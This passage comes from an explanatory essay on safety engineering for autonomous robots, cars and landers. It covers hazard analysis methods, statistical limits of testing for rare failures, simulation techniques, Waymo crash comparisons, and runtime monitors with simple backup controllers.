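3. **Find the unsafe commands.** The analysts take each command and ask when it would lead to a hazard.
4. **Explain them.** The analysts look for reasons why the controller might give an unsafe command, or why the machine might not carry out a safe one.

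In the third step, the analysts check each command for four types of problem. For the command "enter the crossing", the results might be:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The robot stays at the kerb and blocks the ramp, so a wheelchair user has to go round it on the road |
| Given wrongly | The robot enters on red while a bus is approaching |
| Mistimed | The robot enters with three seconds of green left, but needs eight to cross |
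| Stopped too soon or held too long | The robot halts in a traffic lane, or keeps going when a turning car comes towards it |

Crossing a 12-metre road at 1.5 metres per second takes eight seconds. Neither the FMEA table nor the fault tree includes this late start, because every part works and the light really is green.

For the fourth step, Thomas (2013) notes in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that accidents often occur when the controller's picture of the situation is wrong. If the robot enters the crossing on red, the software may have misread the signal, or its map may link the crossing to the wrong light. A remote assistant may have approved the crossing from video that was two seconds old. The analysts turn such explanations into requirements, for example that the robot must check for moving vehicles without relying on the signal.

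This last step depends most on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly to help beginners, who "may get stuck", and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

### Harm without a broken part

Carmakers use an older standard, ISO 26262, to analyse malfunctions, and ISO 21448 to analyse harm that occurs without a malfunction. ISO 21448 defines a triggering condition as a set of circumstances that exposes a weakness in the system. The illuminated advertisement in Tallinn may have been such a condition.

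The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous, as Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, explain. For a delivery robot, the four areas might include:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | An ordinary red light | A new kind of street lamp that does not affect the robot |
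| **Hazardous** | Low sun behind the signal, which makes the colour hard to read | A new advertisement that the software takes for a green light |

Engineers try to shrink the unknown hazardous area by searching for triggering conditions through analysis and testing. Once they find one, they can change the design or restrict the operating domain. Starship restricted the domain by routing its robots around the junction in Tallinn, but only after the accident.

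The size of the unknown hazardous area is hard to estimate. Counting scenarios does not work, because anyone can split one scenario into many, for example by counting bright, dim and flickering advertisements separately. A better measure is the probability that the next crossing falls into this area. Driving data can help estimate how often new situations arise, but not how many of them are dangerous.

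Another approach, borrowed from ecology, estimates the total number of hazards in a system. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, researchers catch and mark some, release them, and later count how many of a second catch have marks. Two hazard analyses of one system can serve as the two catches. If they find *a* and *b* hazards, with *c* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*.

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied both methods to a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. They found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA. Both methods found 13 of the same hazards, so the combined total was 30. The formula gives an estimated total of 21 × 22/13, or about 36, which suggests that both methods missed about six others.

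That estimate is probably too low, because some hazards are easier to think of than others. Both methods tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the search look more complete than it is. A hazard that neither team could have imagined has no effect on the estimate. The count also depends on how finely people divide hazards. For example, two of the STPA hazards each matched two from FMEA.

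### Which method finds more

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at much lower cost. But Sulaman and colleagues found eight of their 30 hazards only with FMEA. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors. Neither method found a hazard involving human error, perhaps because the system needs little human input.

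Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 21 students in three groups. Every group used all three methods, applying each to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system. The students had two hours of training and two hours of work per method.

| Method | Share of all safety requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
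|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took the longest but produced slightly more per minute than FMEA. The shares in the first column add up to 100 percent, so they measure each method's contribution to the combined output, not the proportion of real hazards it found. A method that encourages people to write more requirements will do well on this measure even if the extra ones matter little. The participants were beginners, so experienced analysts might get different results.

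A blind test would be more informative. Researchers give analysts the design of a system that has had an accident, without telling them about the accident, and see whether they find the cause. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body, ran one on a reactor's emergency cooling system. Leveson and Thomas report that in some tests of this kind only STPA found the cause. However, they helped to develop STPA, and they do not say how many tests there were or how often it missed the cause.

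On this evidence, STPA is probably the best single choice for a machine that runs mostly on software, but a team should use a second method as well if it can. In Sulaman and colleagues' comparison of two methods, more than half of the hazards were found by one method but not the other.

### Language models as analysts

A language model can produce a long list of hazards in minutes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 hazard records from car projects and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. All the records concerned one malfunction, in which a car drives forward without a command. The models had to describe what could happen in a given traffic situation and rate the risk under ISO 26262. The rating combines how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid it.

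Wu and colleagues conclude that the models often write plausible descriptions but rate risk poorly, though the detailed scores for the descriptions are mixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models mostly scored above 0.9 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 for matching the engineers' account of how the accident would unfold. They often left out details such as a bend or a slippery road. For the overall risk class, the best model scored 0.26 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common classes equally. A short set of fixed rules did better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

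Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of cases they wrongly placed in the lowest class from 15 to 41 percent. This mistake is dangerous because that class requires no special safety measures. Newer models may do better than those tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Wu and colleagues checked the models' answers against engineers' records, not against accidents. A model would lose marks for proposing a real hazard that the engineers had missed, so the test cannot show whether language models find failures that people do not anticipate.

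Language models may be more useful for proposing rare scenarios, because a simulator can check whether each one causes trouble. Hodge and colleagues built such a system to test a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One model proposed a layout, a second criticised it, and the simulator ran the revised version. The system asked for similar layouts if the robot did badly and for a different one otherwise. The researchers ran 512 of these layouts 50 times each and did the same with two sets of random layouts.

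The robot failed more often and hit more obstacles in the language models' layouts than in the random ones. For example, it got stuck when obstacles were packed closely around its starting point. But the models' layouts usually had the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, while the random layouts varied both numbers. Some of the extra failures may therefore come from crowded rooms. Random layouts with as many obstacles and tiles would have been a fairer comparison.

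This test did not use real incidents either, and none of the obstacles moved. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no absolute measure of how much of the unknown area their system covers. Researchers could test a model on accidents that happened after its training ended, so that the accidents are not in its training data. For example, they could give it a description of a delivery robot from before October 2026 and check whether its list of hazards includes an advertisement behind a traffic light.

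### Hazards that nobody imagines

The National Academies describe identifying every harm a system could cause as the core of safety engineering. But people cannot list harms they do not imagine, and structured questions help only partly. The heading "not given" leads an analyst to consider a robot that stays at the kerb, but the analyst still has to think of the wheelchair user it could block.

Defenders of STPA can reply that engineers need not list every cause. Leveson and Thomas define hazards "regardless of the cause", so a constraint can also prevent accidents whose causes nobody named. In the Tallinn example, the constraint was that approaching vehicles must be able to stop gently. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 78 metres to stop if its driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared to protect standing passengers. The robot should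 therefore enter only if every vehicle within about 80 metres has stopped or is already slowing down enough to stop.

If the robot measures those distances and speeds correctly, this rule keeps it at the kerb whether the false green came from an advertisement, a wrong map or something nobody has thought of. This addresses premise 1 of the argument for concern, that open environments produce situations missing from any list. Engineers have far less to anticipate when they list losses, because there are far fewer losses than causes.

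But they still have to imagine the loss. A rule that the robot must not hit anyone would not have covered the passengers who fell inside the bus. Possible losses also vary with the setting. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project to inspect underground mines with drones, where the worst possible outcome was a fire or explosion. Someone who had only analysed delivery drones might not think of that.

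The constraint also fails if the machine's state estimate is wrong, as Mars Polar Lander's probably was when it cut its engines. A robot whose radar misses the bus will break the rule even though it calculates that it is complying. A cause that nobody imagined can therefore still lead to an accident if it affects the measurements the constraint depends on. The analysis might miss a physical cause, such as an overheating battery next to the radar's cable, because, as Leveson and Thomas acknowledge, a control diagram does not usually show which parts are close together or how a fire would spread.

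Other constraints, unlike limits on distance and speed, are difficult to turn into measurements. For example, a rule against passing a school bus while children are getting off depends on a learned component recognising what is happening around the bus.

Constraints can also conflict. If a speeding car appears when the robot is halfway across, the robot may still be in the lane when the car arrives, whether it stops, reverses or drives on. Engineers can use STPA to find this conflict before anyone builds the robot, but they still have to decide what the robot should do.

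## Why testing cannot rule out rare failures

Hazard analysis finds only the dangers that analysts think of. Tests on real streets can find others, because the machine may meet situations nobody listed. But a failure that happens once in ten million miles will probably not happen in a test of one million. Premise 3 of the argument for concern is that testing cannot sample enough of the situations a machine will meet, and simple statistics show how large the shortfall is.

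### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a car has a probability *p* of failing in each mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with confidence *C* that the failure rate is below *p*, engineers need a test so long that a car with a rate of *p* would get through it with a probability of only 1 − *C*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

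Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*n* ≈ −ln(1 − *C*)/*p*

To show with 95 percent confidence that a car fails less often than a given rate, testers must drive it without a failure for about three times the average distance between failures at that rate. The factor of three comes from −ln(0.05), which is about 3.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to US roads. The table gives the failure rates they used for human drivers and the distances calculated from them. The time column assumes 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

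| Failure | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars | Miles to measure the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 9 weeks | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 4 weeks | 51 million |

The last column allows for failures during the test. Testers have to observe about 96 failures to measure a failure rate to within 20 percent, which takes longer when the car is safer.

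Even a car that is safer than human drivers could be involved in a death during testing. A car twice as safe would have only a 22 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe would have a 74 percent chance. If one death occurs, the test distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

Under the formula, testing takes less time for machines that repeat a short task very often. Starship's delivery robots cross roads 100,000 times a day, so 30 days without a collision would show, at 95 percent confidence, that they collide less than once per million crossings.

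On a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, Phil Koopman called the RAND study dated because researchers have since found further reasons why mileage alone cannot show that a car is acceptably safe. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the question and the calculation were both still current. The two positions are compatible, since Koopman's further reasons make it harder to show that a car is safe.

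### A billion hours

The target most often quoted for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and that an aircraft has many critical systems.

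A billion hours is about 114,000 years. By the formula, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours for 95 percent confidence, which would take 1,000 aircraft 342 years of continuous flight.

Also in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and found none that worked. They first considered running tests faster than real time, which helps with systems that make few decisions. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days for a program that handles one input a month, but more than a million years for one that handles ten inputs a second, as a flight controller does. Extrapolating from the faults that engineers have already found and repaired does not shorten the testing time nearly enough either.

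They also considered combining several programs, written by separate teams, that vote on each answer. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two programs should fail together only about once in ten billion hours, and engineers need to test only the individual programs. But difficult inputs might cause several programs to fail at once, so that joint failures happen once in ten million hours. Engineers could then run the system for 100 years and would probably see no joint failures, so the test would not reveal that their estimate was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

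Littlewood and Strigini derived a rule for how confident an observer should be in a system when they know only that it has run without a failure. After *t*₀ failure-free hours, the chance of another *t* is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. Raising that chance to 99.9 percent would take 999,000 failure-free hours.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers have evidence besides test results, such as the design, the team and the performance of earlier products, but they show how strong that evidence has to be. Someone who can test a system for only 1,000 hours, and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, must more or less believe that before the test begins. A good record with earlier products gives limited support for such a belief. If ten out of ten projects using the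 same method met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the eleventh will miss is still 1 in 12. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

Physical structures are easier to test than software because they usually behave continuously. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 20, so engineers can test it beyond its normal load and leave a margin. But a program that gives the right answer for 20 and 40 may give the wrong one for 30. Learned components have the same weakness. In the LIBERO-Plus experiments, a modest change of camera angle made some robot models fail most of their tasks.

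Faster computers have changed part of this argument. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that engineers could by then simulate far longer tests than in 1993. The main doubt is then about the simulator and the "oracle", the part of a test that decides whether each result was correct. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that testing can never support a useful claim, but it holds for very rare failures, at least before a machine enters service.

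### Situations still unseen

The testing bound concerns failures, while the Good–Turing rule, discussed earlier with Starship's crossings, estimates how often a machine will meet a new type of situation.

Suppose a robotaxi company has logged 5,000 unusual events, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and 400 of them are the only one of their type. If one event were picked at random, there would be an 8 percent chance that the rest of the log contained nothing of its type. The next unusual event has about the same chance of being a new type. If the fleet drives two million miles a week and meets an unusual event every 1,000 miles, it should initially meet about 160 new types a week.

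As with Starship's crossings, the estimate assumes that the data are accurate and that future events will resemble past ones. The events must also be independent, so 50 cars passing the same burst water main should count as one event. If analysts sort events into finer types, more types will occur only once and the estimate will rise. The log will be incomplete if a car's software misclassifies an unusual scene as ordinary and does not record it.

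A software update does not change the streets, so the 8 percent remains a fair estimate. But the old version drove the failure-free miles, so strictly speaking, the count restarts at zero. In practice, most of the software stays the same, and engineers can replay old recordings to see what the new version would do, but they cannot assume that a small change has a small effect. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no upper limit on how much harm a bad fix can do, so confidence in an update has to come largely from running it for a long time.

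Moving to a new city makes both estimates unreliable. Suppose that nine-tenths of unusual events there come from the old mix and one-tenth are local kinds that the fleet has never encountered. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind rises from 8 percent to about 17 percent. The failure rate may change too, and in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for calculating reliability in one environment from reliability in another.

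### Making rare events common

Engineers can produce rare events on demand in a simulator instead of waiting for them, but it is difficult to work out from those simulations how often a vehicle would fail on real roads. One method, importance sampling, makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and gives each resulting crash a smaller weight to compensate.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close once in 100,000 encounters, and the robotaxi crashes in 1 percent of those cases. Its true crash rate is then 1 in 10 million encounters.

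| | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with a dangerous cut-in | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Runs needed for about 100 crashes | 1 billion | 20,000 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | (1/100,000)/(1/2) = 0.00002 |
| Estimated crash rate | 100/1 billion = 1 in 10 million | 100 × 0.00002/20,000 = 1 in 10 million |

Both methods give the same answer with about the same precision, but importance sampling needs 50,000 times fewer runs.

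The weights are accurate only if the figure of 1 in 100,000 is correct. If dangerous cut-ins happen five times as often, the estimated crash rate is five times too low, and more runs will not reveal the mistake. The method can also miss a danger the engineers did not choose to emphasise. Suppose the simulator also contains a fallen ladder, which appears once in a million encounters and causes a crash half the time. Ladders then cause five times as many crashes as cut-ins. But only 10,000 of the 20,000 runs are ordinary, so there is about a 99 percent chance that no ladder appears in them. In that case, the engineers would get a precise-looking estimate that is six times too low.

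Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to search for dangers, so engineers don't have to choose them. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test ACAS X, an aircraft collision-warning system. The algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or a pilot's slow response. It receives a large reward if the aircraft collide and a penalty if they stay far apart. The logarithm of each disturbance's probability is added to the reward, which steers the search toward likely routes to a collision. Three disturbances with a 10 percent chance each have a joint probability of 1 in 1,000, so they score higher than a single disturbance with a chance of 1 in 10,000.

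In 2018, Koren and colleagues used adaptive stress testing, which searches for likely failures, on a simulated car approaching pedestrians at a crosswalk. The search gives engineers realistic examples of failures but doesn't measure how often they occur. If it finds none, the system may be safe, or the search may have missed them.

Feng, Sun and colleagues combined a learned search with importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time and to make a dangerous manoeuvre at well-chosen moments. Ordinary training works poorly because almost all driving is uneventful, so they cut the uneventful moments out of the training data and joined the critical ones together. Then they drove a real automated car around test tracks while its software reacted to the simulated traffic.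 Weighting the crashes to correct for the added danger let them estimate the natural crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary testing. That speedup would reduce RAND's 8.8 billion miles to between 88,000 and 8.8 million.

A later study from the same line of work, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), tested an open-source driving system, Autoware Universe. Autoware passed 6 of 14 standard scenarios and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. The tests also exposed unsafe situations the researchers had not known about, so this kind of simulation can find some unanticipated failures, particularly those caused by unexpected combinations of familiar movements.

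Searching in a simulator is less suited to finding failures that involve things missing from the simulator. Hodge and colleagues explain that engineers usually describe a family of scenarios by listing its parameters and their ranges, then choose a value for each to create a scenario they can run. Anything without a parameter stays the same throughout the family, so if the list has no entry for advertisements behind traffic lights, no search will find the Tallinn accident. Simulators that give the driving software the exact positions of other vehicles also can't reveal when it would misread a camera image. Mathematical proofs can cover every case at once, but only within assumed limits on perception errors, as the magazine Nautilus describes.

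### A thousand simulated Moon landings

A recent lunar study makes the same limit easy to see. Aklan, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Lander-Propulsion-GNC Framework for Autonomous Lunar Powered Descent*, simulated 1,000 descents of a 260-kilogram lander. In each run they varied the starting position and speed, the lander's mass, the strength and direction of the engine's thrust, and a few other quantities. They also programmed ten rare failures:

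- engine shutoff, loss of thrust, nozzle erosion and a propellant leak;
- a jammed engine gimbal (the mount that swivels the engine) and a stuck thruster;
- a power brownout, a computer reset and a sensor failure;
- sloshing propellant.

The guidance software recalculated its path every ten seconds and landed within 12 metres of the target on average. Without recalculation, the average error was 147 metres. The study was meant to test whether recalculation corrects the errors in the model, and these results are evidence that it does.

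The 1,000 simulated runs are much weaker evidence about failures. Each run had about a 2.5 percent chance of including one of the ten failure types, so around 25 runs would have included one. If the ten types were equally likely, each would have occurred two or three times on average, and any given type would have had about an 8 percent chance of never occurring. Even if all 1,000 runs had ended in a safe landing, the testing bound would show only that the chance of a crash is below 0.3 percent, and only under the simulated conditions.

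The accidents described earlier mostly lie outside those conditions. The model tracked the lander's movement but not its rotation, so it could not reproduce Schiaparelli's wrong tilt. The conditions included sensor failure, but the altimeter of HAKUTO-R Mission 1 correctly measured a cliff, and the published model contains no terrain. The model also has no legs that could send a false touchdown signal, as those of Mars Polar Lander probably did. Even a million more runs of the existing model would not account for rotation, terrain or legs, but engineers could add all three, and these accidents give them good reason to.

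### What driverless cars have shown in use

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, and the distances in their table seemed out of reach. The project later became Waymo, which reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance RAND calculated for a test with no deaths.

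However, most of those miles came after the cars had begun to carry passengers, so they could not have served as proof beforehand. Waymo also changed its software and expanded to new cities, while the formula assumes an unchanging system. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths and serious injuries, so it does not settle the question about deaths alone.

The evidence on injuries is now substantial. The two largest recent comparisons come from Waymo itself and from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund.

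| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | Nearly 50 million, July 2021 to December 2024 |
| Cities | Phoenix, San Francisco area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin |
| Comparison group | Human drivers of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas | Human drivers in the same areas and years |
| Injury crashes | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
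| Other results | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police |

Chance cannot explain these differences. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo's cars had about three. If the crashes are independent, the true reduction in such crashes is almost certainly above 85 percent, provided the comparison with human drivers is fair.

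Companies must report even minor contact by a driverless car, while many crashes by human drivers are never reported. Waymo corrects for this by assuming that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo also adjusts the human rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a 2025 journal article by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles and had used similar human benchmarks. Waymo publishes the underlying data, so anyone can check the calculations.

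The IIHS researchers read written accounts of crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, as *Rise of the machines* describes. They found 1.28 such crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Their study is the more independent of the two, although it also relied on Waymo for some of its mileage data.

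AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that Waymo's robotaxis crashed 76 percent less often than human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent less in Los Angeles and 35 percent less in San Francisco, but 4 percent more often in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash over different periods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the choice of benchmark matters a good deal there.

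The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions two more limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the study period, and 22 percent of police-reported crashes by human drivers happen there. Robotaxis also often drive empty, so fewer people are present to be hurt. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that AutoGuide describes, nobody was inside the car. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

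Both studies compare the cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. That is the right comparison for predicting what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. But it is a lenient test of driving skill, since alcohol was a factor in 41 percent of US fatal crashes in the figures Kalra and Paddock used. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat, but Waymo explains that nobody has good data on how many miles such drivers cover.

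Evidence about severe crashes builds up slowly in a new city. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that caused a serious injury or death. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15 percent chance of having none. Less severe injuries are more frequent, and Waymo had found a statistically significant reduction in those in Atlanta after only 5.4 million miles.

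### Fewer injuries and new kinds of failure

Automated cars can crash less often than human drivers and still fail in unanticipated ways, because a crash rate counts all kinds of crash together. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. Suppose that automation prevents 90 percent of the crashes human drivers have, leaving 0.38 per million miles, but adds 0.29 of new kinds. The total would match the 0.67 that Waymo reports, but more than 40 percent of the crashes would be of kinds human drivers rarely have. This split is invented, and the real one may be much more favourable, but the total alone cannot rule it out.

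Waymo's breakdown by crash type is a partial check for unanticipated failures. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected from human drivers, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. The improvement is uneven, but the categories come from human crashes, so a crash caused by a misread hand signal would be counted as an intersection crash.

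Crash statistics leave out other failures entirely. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so these violations usually don't change the crash rate. Waymo's comparison also counts only crashes in which something touches its car. Human crash records work the same way, so the comparison is fair, but it omits injuries caused without contact. If a robotaxi made a bus brake so hard that standing passengers fell, as the delivery robot did in Tallinn, their injuries would not count unless the bus hit the robotaxi.

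Robotaxis that share software can also fail together. Waymo assumes that crashes happen independently when it calculates its margins of error. This is reasonable for human drivers, who don't all make the same mistake on the same day, but a faulty update could make hundreds of robotaxis misjudge the same kind of junction in one morning. Years of good averages would give little warning, because the cars drove the earlier miles on software without the fault.

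The record of driverless cars is therefore strong evidence that a machine can have unanticipated failures without being more dangerous than the people it replaces. Premise 3 concerns rare situations, so this record is not evidence against it. The record also took a fleet several years on public roads to produce.

### Landers cannot build up such a record

Landers have no test record comparable to these miles. By the testing bound, showing a 95 percent success rate at 95 percent confidence takes 59 landings in a row without a failure, and even a 90 percent success rate takes 29. Waymo's cars make more trips than that in a few minutes, but no company has landed on the Moon 29 times. The design also often changes between attempts. For example, ispace's second lander carried a laser rangefinder that had never flown before.

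One successful landing is weak evidence that the next will succeed. Under the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development projects, someone who knows only that a lander succeeded on its one attempt would give the next attempt a two-thirds chance of success. Firefly's engineers know far more than that about Blue Ghost, but almost all of their knowledge comes from analysis, simulation and ground tests of parts.

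Test flights on Earth can fill some of the gap. A drone carrying a guidance system, as in NASA's test of SPLICE, can repeat an approach many times, and an altitude error would at worst destroy the drone. But Earth's air, stronger gravity and familiar ground make these flights different from a Moon landing, and a drone does not arrive from orbit at more than 1,600 metres per second, as a lunar lander does.

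## Monitors, backups and safe states

Hazard analysis and testing miss some failures, so engineers add parts that limit the harm when one occurs. One such part is a runtime monitor, which is separate from the main controller, checks it during operation and can override it. As with the constraints used in hazard analysis, designers do not have to list the controller's possible mistakes, because the monitor responds to the effects of those mistakes.

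Monitors are therefore the main practical answer to premise 2 of the argument for concern, that no specification determines what learned components do in situations it doesn't list. They help only if their measurements are correct and the machine can reach a safe state.

### A simple controller in reserve

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller stands by while a complex one runs the machine. The complex controller performs better, but nobody can fully verify it. The simple one may be slow or clumsy, but engineers can check it thoroughly. The machine repeats these steps many times a second:

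1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the command would take the machine by the next check.
3. If the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety from there, the command goes ahead.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over until the machine is well inside the safe region again.

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose main flight controller has a simpler backup derived from the older Boeing 747.

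Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, state the condition for emergency braking. Engineers choose a set of states and must show that a car that starts braking in any of them stays within the set. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the edge of the set is the same stopping distance as for the warehouse robot described earlier, without the safety margin. The monitor must act once the distance to the obstacle falls to

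*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration. The delay includes the time to process a measurement, the wait until the next check and the time the brakes take to respond. The table assumes a total delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and half that on a wet one.

| Speed | Distance covered during the delay | Monitor must act at (dry) | Monitor must act at (wet) |
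|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.5 m | 7 m | 12 m |
| 50 km/h | 4.2 m | 18 m | 32 m |
| 100 km/h | 8.3 m | 63 m | 119 m |

If the monitor is set for a dry road and the road is wet, a car doing 50 km/h starts braking 18 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 35 km/h. If the monitor is always set for a wet road, it will often brake unnecessarily in dry city traffic. The braking rule is easy to verify, but the deceleration it uses, *a*, is an assumption about the world that can be wrong.

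Measurement errors make the safe region smaller. A cautious rule allows a command only if it would be safe in every situation consistent with the measurements. If a sensor measures 20 metres to an obstacle and could be wrong by three, a monitor following this rule treats the distance as 17 metres. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour would then brake, although the obstacle is probably far enough away. A safety filter is a gentler alternative that changes the command as little as possible instead of handing over control. With ten metres clear on a dry road, it would let a car accelerate only up to about 36 kilometres per hour.

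### Guarding the AI or trusting it

Engineers can put simpler parts around a learned component to contain its mistakes, or they can train, test and analyse the component until they are willing to rely on it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call the first approach "dependability" and the second "trustworthiness". They favour the first because safety engineers traditionally need to understand a critical part almost completely, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. But they see the two as ends of a spectrum and think most systems will need some of both.

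A monitor works best when it can measure everything it needs without AI. For example, if an AI-controlled drone is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can check its position and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Designers can sometimes make this possible by changing the task. A driverless shuttle bus that runs on its own track does not need to recognise cyclists.

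The main difficulty Bloomfield and Rushby identify is that a car on a public street relies on a learned component to perceive its surroundings. A conventional program can act as a monitor by checking whether a planned path would hit anything on the car's internal map, but the learned component produced that map. If the component missed a pedestrian, a path that would hit the pedestrian can still pass the check. The monitor could use its own trained network, but then engineers need a reason to trust that network too.

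One solution is a safeguard that relies on a much simpler model of its surroundings, such as a radar system that triggers the brakes when something solid is close ahead. It does not have to distinguish a pedestrian from a bicycle. The Volvo emergency braking system that Uber had switched off in Tempe was a safeguard of this kind.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that forward collisions are only one kind of hazard. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but did nothing against sideways collisions at intersections. Sudden braking can itself be dangerous. Radar also cannot enforce traffic rules, such as those about school buses.

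A guard may not need to recognise every kind of danger to prevent collisions, because a car has only a few possible responses in the last second, mainly braking and swerving. Bloomfield and Rushby take this argument seriously, but it requires evidence that the guard will choose the right response each time, and it does not help with dangers that involve no collision. For example, they mention that San Francisco had reported dozens of cases of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency services.

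### Layers of protection

Nuclear power stations have several layers of protection. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system steps in if conditions approach the edge of the normal range, and a separate shutdown system stops the reactor if both fail. The shutdown system has to be extremely reliable, but it rarely has to act because of the other two.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for cars. A main AI system drives, a second AI system concentrates on safety, and a conventionally engineered backup can brake in an emergency. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup, which cannot recognise boxes, would brake hard at the last moment. The second AI system might mark the object as an unknown obstruction much earlier and change lanes.

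As a hypothetical example, if the main system makes a dangerous choice once in 1,000 hours and the second system corrects nine out of ten, the backup has to act once in 10,000 hours. If the backup succeeds 99 times out of 100, a dangerous choice gets past both the second system and the backup once in a million hours.

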